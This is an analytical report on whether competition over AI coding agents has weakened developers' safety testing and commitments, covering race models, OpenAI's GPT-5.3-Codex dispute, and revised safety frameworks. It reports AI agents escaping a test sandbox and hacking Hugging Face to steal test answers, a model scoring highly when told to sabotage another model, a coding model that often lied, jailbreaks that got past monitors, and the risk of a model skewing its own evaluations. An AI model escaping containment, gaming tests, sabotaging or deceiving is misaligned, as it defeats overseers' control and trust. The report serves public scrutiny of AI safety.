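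Suppose a firm's payoff is 10 if it and its rival both keep up their safety effort, 2 if only it does, 8 if only its rival does, and 5 if neither does. Keeping up the effort is then the better choice if the firm sees more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. If a new liability law lowers the payoff from cutting corners alone from 8 to 6, that threshold falls to about 43%. The firms can also raise each other's estimate of that chance by being open about what they do. Repeated releases help too, because a firm that cuts corners now can expect its rival to respond next time. But close competition makes cooperation harder because it raises the gain from cutting corners alone.

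*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the assumption that racing is always the better choice whatever the rival does. If neither side builds a dangerous AI, each gets zero. A side that builds alone gains *W* if it succeeds and loses *D* if it causes a disaster, which happens with probability *q*. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%, provided each developer trusts the other to hold back. Without that trust, both may still race. This argument concerns AI that could destroy its own makers. With an ordinary coding agent, the developer probably sees a near-certain gain and a tiny chance of disaster, so it would be tempted to release early even if its rival held back.

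### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety. In a post on its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which developers are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". One version of the argument relies on customers. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* says that building trustworthy systems is a shared responsibility and that "the market agrees". In another version, one developer publishes a safety policy, others copy it, and governments eventually turn it into law.

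Both versions have some support. Customers reward reliability, and Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in 2023. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. But a developer gives up far less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, and argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. A single careless developer can cause a disaster even if all the others have improved.

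Anthropic no longer relies on the race to the top alone, if it ever did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company justified the 2026 revision of its framework mainly on the grounds that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that this had "real commercial consequences". The delay did not prevent the race, because ChatGPT came out in the meantime.

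### Newer models of speed and restraint

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects risk when each divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to leave it worse off. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). In the model, giving each firm more resources makes the outcome safer when there are few firms but more dangerous when there are many.

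In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, but only part of the way, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all. In the paper's main example, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so these figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

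Gan also holds safety effort constant to isolate the choice of speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the 75% would fall only to about 54%. In this example, longer tests would be a poor substitute for slower development.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a rule. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Two level firms that start at the limit of safety knowledge both do better by keeping pace with it than by racing when the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is above

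(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

If racing together would raise profits by 20% a year and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, slowing down becomes more profitable only when the annual chance of disaster exceeds 10%. Even above that threshold, each firm may race if it expects the other to.

Here, information about rivals makes a slowdown easier to sustain, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. If firms can hide their newest models for longer, slowing down is harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The two models differ because teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to compete harder, while firms that observe each other over time can also use it to respond to cheating. Gan adds that developers would slow down if they all published their findings at once, because nobody could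 get ahead.

### Predictions about leaders and lagging firms

The models differ on which firm takes the most risk. In the 2013 model, a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Fudenberg and Koh's model has an equilibrium in which firms slow down, where the leader may pause but the firm behind always races. In that model, the firm behind adds no risk by racing until it catches up, but in practice a lagging firm's coding agent can do harm too. In Choi and colleagues' model, a lagging firm has a reason to be patient, since it can learn from the leader's mistakes.

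An experiment gives some support to the idea that firms take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe had a payoff of 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2.0 against an Unsafe one, while Safe had payoffs of 1.0 and 0.6 (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

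Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high. If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another, and it disappeared for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The researchers found these patterns after their preregistered predictions had failed. No one outside the race could be harmed in the game, so it can't show how developers treat harm to others.

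The table turns the main arguments into predictions about coding agents, with evidence that would count against each.

| Prediction | Basis | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leader's safety effort falls as its lead shrinks | Armstrong and colleagues | Anthropic tested as thoroughly after OpenAI and Google caught up as before |
| A firm makes less safety effort while it is behind | Fernández Domingos and Han | OpenAI and Google tested as thoroughly when behind as when level |
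| Cuts fall mainly on tests for harm to outsiders | Askell and colleagues | Developers cut tests of reliability and data security just as much |
| Firms follow a rival's cuts | Fernández Domingos and Han | Other developers keep their safeguards after a rival weakens its own |
| Firms follow a rival's improvements without a law | Anthropic | Lagging firms add safeguards only when a law requires them |

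Comparing a developer with its own past is a better test than comparing developers with each other, because developers already differed in their attitudes to safety before they sold coding agents. The time between finishing a model and releasing it is an imperfect measure of safety effort. AI can now run some tests faster, so a shorter period may include as much testing as before. A long delay may also have nothing to do with safety, as when Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was weak at coding.

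## Has the race cut safety testing before release?

Competition has probably shortened some safety tests and delayed some safety reports, but little of the evidence is about coding agents in particular. The best-documented dispute over a coding model concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI tested it at length for misuse by criminals, but released it without other safeguards that critics say the company's own rules required. Developers have also held some powerful models back from most customers, which would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom.

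### GPT-5.3-Codex and its "High" rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, as part of its effort to regain the lead in coding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework, below Critical. A High model can automate either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and use of serious software flaws.

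This danger comes from coding skill, because an agent that can find bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex later passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

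OpenAI did not consider this to be proof, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a well-protected target. The security company Irregular also tested the model on a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI still applied the High rating because it could not rule out the ability. The framework bars the release of a High model without safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company willing to skip safety measures to catch up could have used the same evidence to justify a lower rating.

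The new safeguards were mostly against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, such as help with stealing passwords. A fast classifier sends conversations about cybersecurity to a slower model, which checks whether a request or answer is dangerous. OpenAI can then send risky requests to a weaker model or restrict the account. People who often use the riskier functions for legitimate security work have to verify their identity.

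On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the slower model caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous, which is about three false alarms for each dangerous answer it caught. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss fewer real threats. The table shows how outsiders fared when they tried to get past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests.

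| Testers | Time spent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teamers looking for universal jailbreaks | 1,375 hours | 6 complete and 14 partial jailbreaks |
| Red-teamers looking for dangerous content the monitor missed | 2,151 hours | 132 confirmed misses |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 10 hours | 1 universal jailbreak, which worked on 78% of requests within 200 tries |

OpenAI did not delay the release over these results. It promised to fix the gaps and argued that its other safeguards would catch many people who got past the monitor. Hours of testing are a poor measure of thoroughness, since OpenAI noticed that skilled groups found jailbreaks faster and some less skilled groups found none. The red-teamers worked with earlier models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex in January, but OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much.

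Even so, competition does not seem to have cut testing to a minimum, since it included more than 3,500 hours of attacks. The monitor mainly protects people who never bought Codex, and its false alarms inconvenience some who did. This launch therefore doesn't fit the prediction that a developer under pressure cuts protection for outsiders first. OpenAI also worked on a failure that customers would notice. It trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

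### The safeguards OpenAI left out

OpenAI's framework also describes safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the developer or sabotaging research. These safeguards matter both before and after release, because OpenAI's own staff use new models heavily. They matter more when a model has a High rating in cybersecurity, since a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's controls.

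OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of Codex for five months, but the monitor checked an agent's actions only after the fact. It could raise an alarm if an agent deleted a database, for example, but couldn't prevent the deletion. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring was not adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use, but argued that no such report was necessary.

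The argument depended on how to read the framework. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High rating in cybersecurity triggered these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings differ only for a model rated High in cybersecurity that lacks this autonomy, and OpenAI said this was true of GPT-5.3-Codex.

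The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). It requires them to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Companies can largely decide what to promise in the framework, but they must then follow it. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the law a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

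Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. OpenAI said the model had gone through its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

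OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for that ability.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and it failed all the multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, rarely saw it act deceptively. But when Apollo told it to sabotage another model, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's case for leaving out the safeguards relied partly on such an argument.

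The critics are right that a rule is weak if its author can decide what it means on the day it first applies. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because no court has interpreted the wording. Any penalty would be small. Gallagher puts the maximum under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait for a stronger monitoring system, and customers could not see what was missing. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI thought the safeguards were necessary and skipped them to keep up with Anthropic. Competition over coding agents may therefore have influenced OpenAI's decision, but this case does not prove that it did.

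### What California has found

California had published no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. It announced a formal investigation of OpenAI only in September, after a much more serious incident with later models.

That incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Agents running on these models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

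The attack reopened the February dispute, because agents that work for days without help seem to have long-range autonomy. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The attack suggests that OpenAI's reason for leaving out the safeguards had stopped applying to its newest models within about five months, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

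Some experts told Nolan that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported the critics but admitted that it leaves room for dispute. One version of the Critical test requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been serious enough to meet it.

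California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident alongside broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become relevant because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general.

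Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

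No court has tested these allegations. If true, they would show that the wish to move fast made OpenAI's experiments less safe. Competition would be an obvious reason for that wish, but Bonta's charge is about speed in general rather than the contest over coding agents.

The complaint also raises a question about disclosure. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The undisclosed cases may be less serious than the published ones, but outsiders can't check. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details, while OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general. The gap shows that a system card may reveal little about what happens during development, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason OpenAI didn't disclose the other cases.

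In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). An expert told Fortune that a stricter law could also help OpenAI keep its head start by creating an obstacle for competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both possible motives. Because a stricter law would also bind OpenAI's large competitors, OpenAI would lose less ground by doing extra safety work.

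### Shorter tests and late reports

The strongest evidence that competition has cut testing time comes from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a general reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough, and the newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals.

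OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can make a known test much faster, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Several insiders described the change and linked it to competition, which is fairly good evidence that competition had an effect. The evidence concerns competition in general rather than coding agents in particular, since OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI on all-purpose models and Claude Code was still a preview.

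Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish the model card until mid-April, about three weeks later. The first version was six pages, and experts complained that it had little detail about the safety tests. Google said that the early release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. People could already use the model, so calling it experimental did not reduce their need for the information. The late disclosure doesn't show that Google tested less. A wish to keep up with rivals is a plausible cause of the delay, but no evidence links the delay to coding.

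Gallagher describes a similar dispute in February 2026. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning, which then scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional tests and found the update safe. Google did not publish those tests at the time. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, the public waited a week for the relevant safety information. However, the update was aimed at reasoning in general, not at coding agents.

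xAI's case involves coding more directly. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

This defence has some merit, since programmers don't turn to a coding model for facts in conversation, as many people do with a chatbot. But an agent that misreports what it did to a codebase can also cause harm, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with agents. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own safety limit and gave coding as the reason. This is the clearest example of a coding product receiving an exception, although xAI did not say that it needed the exception to catch up.

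### Two launches on one day

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at the same hour and that Anthropic moved its release forward by 15 minutes. The change shows how closely they competed for attention, but 15 minutes is too short to affect months of safety work. Showing that competition cut testing would require evidence that one of the companies moved its release forward by days or weeks and dropped tests as a result.

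In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had used the model in Claude Code to repair the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the tests meant to measure it.

If Claude repairs a script that counts how often Claude breaks a rule, a mistake in the repair, deliberate or not, could make the count too low. A person can catch the mistake by reading the code, but Anthropic uses Claude because its staff have little time. Anthropic's admission is good evidence that the evaluation staff were in a hurry. However, Anthropic did not say that competition caused the hurry, and deadlines also put people under time pressure at companies without close rivals.

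Agents can also fit more testing into the same time, but whether the result is safer depends on how carefully people check their work.

### What staff have said

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety framework, said the original rules put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the abilities the rules covered, Gallagher reports. A finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

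Karnofsky's account shows how competition could weaken a test without shortening it. Staff can run every planned evaluation and still feel pressure to interpret an unclear result in the convenient way. Such pressure could matter in a judgment like OpenAI's about the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex. Karnofsky was talking about competition between frontier developers in general and did not mention coding agents.

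Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the wider debate with a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. Coxon's resignation is evidence of serious concern inside a leading company, but the warning included no example of a test that Anthropic shortened or dropped.

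David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries weight because that job was close to the work that precedes a release, but a general judgment about culture can't show how much testing time OpenAI lost or whether competition over coding agents was the cause.

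On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that evaluates OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

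Outsiders can't settle that dispute without seeing the messages. The dispute still matters for testing because outside evaluators depend on what a developer's staff are willing to tell them, and the three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Also in October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. Neither the dismissals nor METR's findings show an effect of competition.

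### Staged releases and longer system cards

Developers have sometimes given up sales for the sake of safety by staging a release, which means giving a model to a limited group before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair security flaws before attackers had a similar model. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders at the end of October. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in its own products before offering it through its API.

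These decisions are evidence against the simplest prediction of the race models, that nobody holds back a finished product. Google's decision is especially striking because the company was still behind in coding and had promised a large improvement. But its delay was short, as all developers could use Carbon from November 10. A staged release can also serve commercial purposes by attracting attention, winning security companies as early customers, and limiting demand while computing power is scarce. The AI developers did show restraint, but it is hard to estimate how much they lost by it.

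Competition over coding agents may have made staged releases more necessary, because agents that are better at coding are also better at attacking software. A developer could therefore do more safety testing with each release and still cover a smaller share of the danger, so more testing alone doesn't show that safety effort is keeping up.

System cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages, and the one for Opus 4.6 was over 200. This suggests that competition has not stopped developers from running and describing more tests. However, page counts measure disclosure better than they measure testing, and developers can now use AI to produce pages quickly.

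A system card's content is more informative than its length. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reported the jailbreaks, the weak spots in its monitor and its lack of a good test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project relied on such admissions for its complaint. A developer that published less would have given its critics less evidence, so laws such as SB 53 need to make withholding this information at least as risky for developers as disclosing it.

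Staged releases and misuse monitors mainly control what customers can do with a model. They do little to control what the model does inside the company that built it, where engineers may use it for weeks or months before anyone else. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

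## Have the developers' safety commitments changed under competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks so that some of their duties depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that applies when rivals are careless, and in February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause. Google DeepMind and Meta mostly added to their frameworks in the same period and gave reasons other than competition. Since the autumn of 2026, leaders of several companies have spoken in favour of slowing down together, but they have not agreed on what to limit or how to check that the limits are kept.

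### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it judged the remaining risk to be medium or lower, whatever other companies did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025. OpenAI must still put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High, but it can now relax its requirements in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer builds or releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

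Before weakening its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI added the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals want an AI's help with an attack, and OpenAI's safeguards block 90 of them. If no other model is good enough, the safeguards prevent 90 attempts. If a rival's unprotected model is just as good and 80 of the 90 switch to it, the safeguards prevent only 10. Honest customers face just as many false alarms in either case.

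Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The quotation alone makes the exception look looser than it is, because OpenAI's announcement gave the conditions in the next sentence. But the exception is also broader than the quotation suggests. Under the framework itself, a rival only has to develop such a system, not release it, which OpenAI would find hard to confirm from outside.

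Rivals can also affect an ordinary release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework doesn't specify how much weight this factor carries, and the three conditions don't apply to it.

Claude Code was still a preview when OpenAI wrote the exception, so competition over coding agents can hardly explain it. OpenAI also did not invoke the exception for GPT-5.3-Codex, arguing instead that its framework had never required the missing safeguards.

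### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. If the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

This promise was no longer unconditional by October 2024, although Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* describes it as unconditional. In a footnote to that year's version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added an exception with much the same logic six months later.

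Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went much further. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. A separate appendix covers its promises about rivals. According to TIME, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

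A developer in a close race can rarely be sure that it is ahead. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and Google were level on the Coding Agent Index. The new pause is therefore least likely to apply when competition is closest, which is also when most race models predict that developers will be least cautious.

Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for changing its safety commitments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense amid such competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). In a statement cited by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. Another reason it gave was that it had learned a great deal about the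 old policy's benefits and shortcomings.

Critics replied that a promise means little if a company drops it once it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety promises. He also asks why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

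Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company would have left the others free to continue. But the old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to finish its safeguards on time, and that reason is now weaker. Competition in general explains the change better than Anthropic falling behind in coding agents, because its lead there was growing in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, four revisions and less than five months after version 3.0, and still has the appendix on competitors.

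### How one exception could lower everyone's standards

Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. If the three all had an exception like OpenAI's, each could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then dropped to 30%, the others could drop further, so the least careful developer would in effect determine how low everyone else could go.

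If developers began lowering their safeguards in response to one another, OpenAI's conditions would slow the process. OpenAI can't let its safeguards fall below those of a careless rival, and it has to announce that it is lowering them, which gives critics and governments a chance to object. But other developers would see the announcement too, and they could use it to justify lowering their own safeguards.

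The condition about overall risk does not limit the combined effect of several companies' changes, because each company judges only its own. Suppose the careless model has raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 5%, and five other developers each find that weaker safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points. Each might reasonably call that increase too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk to 6%.

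It can also be hard to tell which of two companies is more protective, because one may be better at blocking criminals and the other at preventing theft of its model. OpenAI makes that judgment itself, though it has promised to share supporting information. It has not promised to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

Competition for employees can also raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a capability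 race, and that its own standards are still far too low.

### Changes with other justifications

Most of the other revisions did not rely on rivals' conduct. The table shows the main ones.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | tested for dangerous powers of persuasion | handles persuasion through product rules | persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm |
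| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | lower security standard for misuse risks | adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups | more capable models and new evidence |
| Meta, April 2026 | covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | also covers loss of control | more capable and more personal AI |
| xAI, June 2026 | listed thresholds that it "may utilize" | full risk assessment at least once a year | experience with models and their likely abilities |

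In its framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics told Fortune that dropping persuasion from the framework made tests for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI later published a separate framework for its legal obligations that covers "harmful manipulation", a closely related risk. Regulation therefore seems to have brought back part of what OpenAI had dropped.

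OpenAI also made a change that it reportedly left out of its own list. Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quotes a critic who noticed that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some extra training). The framework's text largely supports the critic. If the original model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires nothing more of a fine-tuned version unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This matters for coding because developers often make coding models by fine-tuning general ones.

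Another reason OpenAI gave for its 2025 revision was that it could now release better models more often than ever and needed automated tests that could keep up. This was a practical response, but OpenAI accepted the faster schedule and fitted its testing to it.

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the third expanded the risks it covers and refined how the company assesses them. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in the same month as news of Google's strike team for coding. Google therefore raised its written standards while it was behind on coding. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement, but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on the company's own judgment.

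According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the whole industry adopts them. This is an argument for common rules, but a company could also use it to justify doing less on its own.

Meta replaced its old framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* when it released Muse Spark. The new framework includes loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The old framework reserved the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only matched what Meta's rivals already offered would not have qualified.

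xAI's commitments are the loosest. The thresholds that xAI (2025) said it "may utilize" included the limit on lying that its coding model exceeded a week later. In the version of December 31, xAI (2025) sorted risks by how a model behaves, for example how easily users can get past its safeguards or whether it tends to deceive them. It published that version the day before California's SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the law prompted it. The current rules let xAI (2026) go a year between full assessments, with smaller tests in between. xAI released two Grok models within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, so one full assessment may have to cover several models.

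The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth, with a failing grade. Anthropic came first even though it had dropped its commitment to pause. The index also grades research and transparency, so the ranks reflect more than the wording of the companies' safety frameworks.

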